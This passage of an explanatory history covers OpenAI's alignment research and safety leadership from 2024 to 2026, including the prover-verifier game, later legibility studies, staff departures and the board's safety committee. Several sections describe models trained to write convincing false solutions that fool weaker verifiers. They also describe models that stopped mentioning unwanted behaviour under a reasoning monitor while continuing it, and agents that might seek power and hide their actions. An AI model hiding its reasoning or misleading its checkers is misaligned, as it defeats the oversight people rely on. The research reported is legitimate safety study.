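The method behaved similarly with verifiers that used from a thousandth to about a sixtieth of the prover's compute, but it broke down with a verifier ten times smaller than the smallest of these. Training became unstable, and one solution to the problem about Shawna's father drifted into irrelevant sums of money and gave the answer 385. The method also failed with a verifier as large as the prover. The verifier did not become more robust over the rounds, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. The researchers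 thought a prover might more easily predict the mistakes of a similar verifier, though they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

Some of the human evidence is much weaker. All the human data on sneaky solutions, and on legibility with the equal-sized verifier, came from an earlier pilot with only ten contractors, who had a minute for each solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. The researchers warned that practice or fatigue may have affected the results. In the abstract, however, they state without qualification that people became worse at judging sneaky solutions as training went on. Fatigue could explain that decline, but practice can't, because it should have made people better.

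### Limits of the method

The experiment used one easy set of problems, each with a known answer. OpenAI emphasised that the method reduces the need for people to judge legibility, and no one did rate the solutions' readability during training. But the training depended on knowing which solutions were correct, which nobody can reliably tell for the problems that worried Sutskever and Leike. The researchers did not test whether the habit of writing clearly would carry over to those problems.

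The human study has a related weakness. Its judges were adults checking primary-school maths, and most of them could presumably have solved the problems themselves with enough time. The 45-second limit stood in for a difference in ability, but being rushed is different from being unable to follow an argument even with a month to study it. Training against a small model did help people, which is encouraging and surprised the researchers. No one knows, however, whether a person reading the work of a much more capable model would fall within the range of verifier sizes that worked.

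Another problem is that the model used the same text to work out its answer and to persuade the verifier, so training that text to be convincing may limit the model's accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues also warned that such training could encourage a model to hide its intentions. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes later experiments in which models trained against a monitor of their reasoning stopped mentioning unwanted behaviour but continued it. This evidence is indirect, because the school-maths verifier was looking for wrong answers rather than bad intentions, but it makes the warning more credible.

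Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, criticised the structure of the game. Kirchner and colleagues had tested only the format from Anil's paper, in which the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. Hammond and Adam-Day showed that in this format, for some problems, an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system. In theory, the format can handle only claims that have a short written proof. A verifier that can ask questions over many rounds can check what computer scientists believe is a much larger class of claims.

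This does not undermine the school-maths results, because a worked solution to such a problem is already a short proof. It matters more for harder tasks, for which Kirchner and colleagues had suggested games with several rounds. Hammond and Adam-Day tested some of these on programs with planted bugs, using GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o mini as the verifier. Every format did modestly better than a verifier trained alone, and two with repeated questioning did best, improving accuracy by around 11%. But a change in the training procedure also made the lone verifier much more accurate, so the questioning may not explain all of the improvement.

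They also warned that these games train a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, and that the skill might work on people. This concern applies directly to OpenAI's design because one model plays both roles. The helpful prover was also trained to write convincing falsehoods, and a change of instructions might be enough to make it write them again.

### Tests in 2026

Kirchner and colleagues had suggested having one model solve the problem and another rewrite its solution for the reader. Kim and Lee (2026) built this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver only for correctness, then a "translator" that turned its work into a checkable solution with the same answer. On school maths, the solver scored 57.0% and the translator 56.9%. A model trained in a game like OpenAI's scored 22.3%, up from 9.6% before training.

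That suggests the legibility tax is avoidable, but the experiment provides little evidence about legibility itself, because Kim and Lee did not test their solutions on people. Their version of the original game also performed worse than OpenAI's, keeping only about a quarter of the accuracy gain. They acknowledged that their version gave the model no space to reason before writing its proof, which may have contributed to the weaker result. A translator can help someone check an answer, but its text is not the solver's own reasoning, so it wouldn't show how the solver reached that answer.

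In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether strong models are legible without special training. They gave weaker models the opening parts of about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models and measured how often the weaker models could finish the problem. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but ranked eleventh for how much its reasoning helped. Higher accuracy was weakly correlated with less helpful reasoning, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the most accurate models, ranked first for helpfulness.

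*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) uses the sneaky role differently. Its sneaky search agent looks for evidence that is sufficient to answer a question but so difficult that another model wrongly declines to answer.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports a test of soundness on much harder material, graduate-level science questions. The prover, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the right answer but was instructed to defend a wrong one to a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, over up to 12 rounds. The verifier accepted the wrong answer in 6.1% of runs, and in 9.1% when the prover also had the information that the verifier was a smaller model. These rates are fairly low, but the researchers had not trained the prover to beat this verifier, whereas OpenAI had trained its sneaky provers to beat theirs. Such training could well raise the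 rates.

Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in September 2026 that models' thoughts would keep getting harder to monitor. OpenAI disputed a report that a new technique in its latest model may have made the model's thoughts less transparent. Fortune (2026) reported that Kokotajlo, who had signed the June 2024 letter, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring.

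### Schulman's part in the summer's research

Schulman was not an author of the prover-verifier paper, but he was one of four people thanked in the acknowledgements for feedback on drafts. Kirchner and colleagues credited the project to the Superalignment Games team, part of the group that OpenAI had broken up in May. Leike, Harri Edwards and Yuri Burda, three of the six authors, had already left the company.

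The prover's instructions in the paper give the date as 5 February 2024, which suggests that at least some of the experiments took place before Schulman took over. The authors consulted web pages in the reference list on 20 and 29 May, so they were still writing after he took over.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) also thanked Schulman for comments on the manuscript of *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, which OpenAI had released on 27 June. They trained a model called CriticGPT to point out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT helps the person checking the text, whereas the prover-verifier game makes the text itself easier to check. People preferred reviews written with CriticGPT's help to those written by a person without it more than 60% of the time, according to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024). The work came from the Superalignment team's scalable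 oversight group, and the researchers had spent several months collecting data.

Schulman was listed ninth of ten authors on the summer's paper on rule-based rewards. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) broke OpenAI's policy on unsafe requests into simple yes-or-no statements, such as whether a refusal sounds judgemental. A language model checked each answer against them, and the results became part of the reward in training. This method scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for training on human safety ratings, mainly because the model refused fewer harmless requests.

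Achiam, who had criticised the June letter, also co-wrote the paper. It concerns the everyday behaviour of chatbots, a subject much closer to Schulman's earlier work than the oversight of superhuman models. OpenAI had used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4 in 2023, according to The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards*, so the work did not originate with his new post.

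## Two changes of post: Aleksander Madry in July, John Schulman in August

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, two weeks after Leike resigned and shortly after the company began training its next frontier model. Directors Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman led the committee. OpenAI also appointed five staff members to it: Schulman, head of alignment science; Aleksander Madry, head of preparedness; Lilian Weng, head of safety systems; Matt Knight, head of security; and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist.

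The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman sat on both the committee that reviewed his company's safeguards and the board that received its advice. The committee's first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes, due by 26 August. By then Madry and Schulman had both left the posts for which OpenAI had named them, Madry after about seven weeks and Schulman after ten.

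### Madry's reassignment

Madry, a professor on leave from MIT, had set up the Preparedness team in 2023 to assess whether OpenAI's most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The team looked at cyberattacks, persuasion, a model's ability to act on its own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It measured what a model could do in anyone's hands, while Schulman's researchers worked on what a model would try to do. Both matter, because a perfectly obedient model might still help someone make a weapon. Sources cited by Fortune (2024) said staff had only nine days to test GPT-4o for safety before its launch in May 2024.

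In the week of 15 July, when the prover-verifier paper came out, OpenAI told its staff that Madry was moving to research on AI reasoning. The Information made the move public the following week in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* (2024). The company had told employees that he would have a "bigger role within the research organization", but a person who saw the announcement thought the new job looked much less prominent. In CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*, sources also said that OpenAI had removed him. OpenAI responded that he would still do core safety work.

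On 23 July, Altman wrote that Madry was working on a new and very important research project, and that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Weng were taking over Preparedness "as part of unifying our safety work", Reuters reported (Kaur and Biswas, 2024). Tejal Patwardhan, a researcher, would manage much of the team's work.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. A company can take someone off one job because it wants them in another, and reasoning was a significant area of work at OpenAI, which released its first reasoning model, o1, that September. The accounts don't establish whether Madry wanted to move, and he did not respond to Reuters. He stayed for almost two more years, so it is less likely that he had fallen out badly with the company.

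Madry's move could have weakened Preparedness even if he made it willingly. In April 2025 a former senior employee told the newsletter Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only one of OpenAI's safety staff who was "empowered at all". This is one anonymous opinion, and it seems a little unfair to Schulman, a co-founder who was still at OpenAI when Madry moved. But if it is even roughly right, the team lost an influential leader, and the size of his new job did not make up for that.

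CNBC and Obsolete pointed out that the move came days before the senators' letter to Altman about safety. The letter went out on Monday 22 July, after OpenAI had told its staff about the move, so the move could not have been a response unless the company knew the letter was coming. Neither article offers evidence that it did. It is also hard to see how moving the head of catastrophic-risk testing would have helped OpenAI with senators who were asking about that kind of work. The move is unlikely to have prompted the letter either, since the press reported it only in the week the senators wrote to Altman. OpenAI faced so many complaints that summer that a change in its safety leadership would have fallen close to one of them on almost any date.

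### The Preparedness post after Madry

Quiñonero Candela stayed in the post for about eight months. In April 2025 he announced on LinkedIn that he had become an "intern" on a team applying AI to healthcare, and that he was writing code again after 11 years. A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had spread the preparedness work across several teams. A staff committee called the Safety Advisory Group now made decisions about safeguards. Its leaders served one-year terms, and Sandhini Agarwal led it at the time. OpenAI had thus centralised the decisions but dispersed the testing, less than a year after Altman had spoken of unifying the safety work.

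OpenAI later sought a single head of preparedness again. Rogelberg (2025), in *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*, reported Altman's warning that the job would be stressful. In February 2026 the job went to Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic. On taking it, Scandinaro wrote of "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. The post had apparently been empty for most of a year, while OpenAI kept releasing more capable models.

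Madry left OpenAI in May 2026 to start a venture on the economic effects of AI, according to AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*, a summary of a report in The Verge. The summary wrongly dates his reassignment to the summer of 2025.

### Schulman's resignation

On 5 August 2024 Schulman told his colleagues in a note that he was leaving for Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021. He posted the note publicly the same day. *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup* (Goldman, 2025) quotes most of it. He wanted to deepen his "focus on AI alignment" and return to "hands-on technical work". At Anthropic he expected to gain new perspectives and work with people "deeply engaged with the topics" that most interested him.

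Schulman called the decision a personal one and wrote, "I'm not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI." He said the company's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area".

Altman replied by calling Schulman "a brilliant researcher, a deep thinker about product and society" and a great friend, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*. Leike, who had joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI in May, wrote that he was "very excited to be working together again", according to NBC DFW.

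Schulman's wish for technical work is easy to believe, because he had spent the summer in charge of other people's research and was named only in the acknowledgements of much of it. The following spring, Quiñonero Candela gave a similar reason for leaving Preparedness.

Schulman's denial is harder to assess. Executives rarely criticise a company when they leave, and he had friends at OpenAI and had helped to found it. But he didn't have to mention alignment funding at all, and he was probably free to complain, since OpenAI had by then told the senators that it had voided its non-disparagement agreements. His volunteering a specific claim in the company's favour therefore deserves some weight.

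The claim and Leike's complaint about compute could both be true, because Leike was describing the months before Schulman took over. Leaders may have treated alignment better after Leike embarrassed them, or they may have found a co-founder harder to refuse, as Mowshowitz had predicted. Altman had said the week before that OpenAI was still committed to using 20% of its computing resources for safety. But neither he nor Schulman gave figures for what alignment research received that summer, so outsiders cannot check how committed the leaders were.

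### The loss of safety staff

Many people saw Schulman's resignation as one more loss in a long series. Three weeks later, Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of AGI remained. She named Schulman, Sutskever and Leike among those who had left, along with the researchers Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov.

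The estimate came from Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in April. He knew the field well and still had friends doing safety work there, but he was counting from outside the company, and Goldman does not explain whom he included. The ten people Goldman names, plus Kokotajlo, Saunders and Aschenbrenner, make thirteen, which lends some support to his estimate of a fall of about fourteen. OpenAI sent Fortune a statement saying it was proud of its safety record, but did not offer a different number.

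The figure covers a small group of people concerned with the long-term risks of very powerful AI. OpenAI had other staff working on the safety of its existing products, and some former members of the Superalignment team had moved to teams where they could continue similar research. By October, Fortune was making a much broader claim than Kokotajlo's. It no longer attributed the figure to him and reported as established fact that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left.

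Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products, though he said he could not speak for all of them. He also described a "chilling effect" on publishing research about the risks of AGI. Miles Brundage, who led the company's AGI Readiness team, resigned in October, and OpenAI broke up his team too. He cited limits on publishing as one of his reasons for leaving, which gives Kokotajlo's account of the chilling effect some support.

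The evidence is weaker for Schulman. His own explanation contradicts Kokotajlo's, and other senior people who didn't work on safety were also leaving. Peter Deng, a vice president for consumer products, left at about the same time. Brockman announced that he was taking the rest of the year off on the same day that Schulman announced his departure. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing TechCrunch, noted that only three of the 11 founders remained. Some of this was probably ordinary turnover at a company that had grown very fast and had nearly collapsed the previous November. Without a departure rate for the rest of OpenAI, nobody can say how much higher the rate was on the safety teams. Brockman's leave is also poor evidence of an exodus, because by August 2026 he was more involved in the company than ever, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

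Schulman's departure could have been both a personal choice and part of OpenAI's wider loss of alignment researchers. He wanted to work with people deeply engaged in alignment, and several such people had left OpenAI by August, including one who was already at Anthropic. Each departure gave those who remained one less reason to stay, even if the company's leaders were generous with money and chips. This is a guess about Schulman's motives, but it fits his note better than a quarrel over resources or a simple wish to write code, which he could presumably have done at OpenAI.

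### Schulman's move to Thinking Machines Lab

Schulman left Anthropic in February 2025, after about five months, to join the startup that Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, had founded after resigning in September 2024. The startup soon took the name Thinking Machines Lab. He praised Anthropic's "stimulating research environment" and its people, but said he had found another opportunity "extremely compelling", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman's brief stint at Anthropic comes to an end*. Anthropic said only that he had decided to pursue new opportunities.

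This makes the August note look less complete. Schulman had moved to deepen his focus on alignment, but he left one of the main centres of alignment research within half a year and did not mention alignment among his reasons. The startup had announced no clear product direction at the time, so he may have expected to continue the same work there. The move is also weak evidence that he had not left OpenAI in anger over its treatment of safety. Kahn's sources had said Murati was among the executives involved in the decisions that kept compute from the Superalignment team, and Schulman chose to work for her again.

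### Who led alignment after Schulman

OpenAI does not seem to have announced a successor to Schulman as head of alignment science. In September 2024 it created a Mission Alignment team under Achiam. Despite its name, the team's job, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, was to promote the company's stated mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, which is a different task from alignment research. Several later articles nonetheless call it the successor to the Superalignment team. The Mission Alignment team had seven employees when OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 and gave Achiam the title of "chief futurist".

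Johannes Heidecke, who succeeded Weng as head of safety systems in 2024, probably took over some responsibility for alignment research. His work covered model alignment and the preparedness evaluations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Mia Glaese was head of alignment by July 2026, Gizmodo reported when Heidecke left. OpenAI then put her in charge of its safety teams too, gave her the new title of vice president of research and safety, and made Saachi Jain interim head of safety systems. Scandinaro remained head of preparedness, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

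Glaese's job was therefore much larger than Schulman's had been. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that safety staff needed to be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models. He also said OpenAI was training models faster and had far less time between releases, which made safety work harder to coordinate. Critics replied that a safety team inside the research organisation has less power to delay a product. OpenAI had made much the same argument as Chen when it dispersed the Superalignment team, and had met much the same objection.

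Chen's case had become stronger in one respect, because a team that sees each model only at the end has little chance to change it when the company releases models every few weeks. But the faster schedule also makes it more important that someone outside the research organisation can stop a release. The new structure did not bring immediate calm. In August, Axios relayed a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation. Agarwal and Achiam had also left by then.

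### The committee without Altman

The power to stop a release had meanwhile gone to the Safety and Security Committee. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies how to make AI systems robust, joined the board and the committee on 8 August 2024, three days after Schulman's announcement. Altman was still on the committee. OpenAI's notice, *Zico Kolter Joins OpenAI's Board of Directors* (2024), mentioned the committee's "technical experts" but no longer named them.

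On 16 September OpenAI published the results of the 90-day review and announced that the committee would become an independent oversight body of the board. Kolter would chair it, with D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June. All four were already members. OpenAI had made the committee independent by removing Altman, Taylor and all the staff, so Schulman and Madry would have lost their seats that month even if they had kept their jobs. OpenAI gave no reason for Altman's removal, and its spokesperson declined to comment when Obsolete asked in April 2025.

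The committee also gained authority to oversee launches together with the full board and to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). This was a real improvement, because the committee could previously only advise and had the chief executive among its leaders. Its weakness is that it relies largely on briefings from company leaders to learn about a model's safety, and it can't delay a release over a danger it hasn't been told about. OpenAI also promised it regular contact with the safety and security teams.

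The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the business, and oversees safety at both. In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano as a director. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and had done much of the early work on RLHF. His appointment gave the committee an alignment specialist again, though the earlier one had been an employee. He is only a non-voting observer on the board of the business.

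Christiano is far more worried than Schulman was in his interview with Patel. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, though he stressed that these were rough personal estimates. One of his reasons was that developers train AI agents to maximise reward, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to make the risk acceptable, and he asked the public to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.
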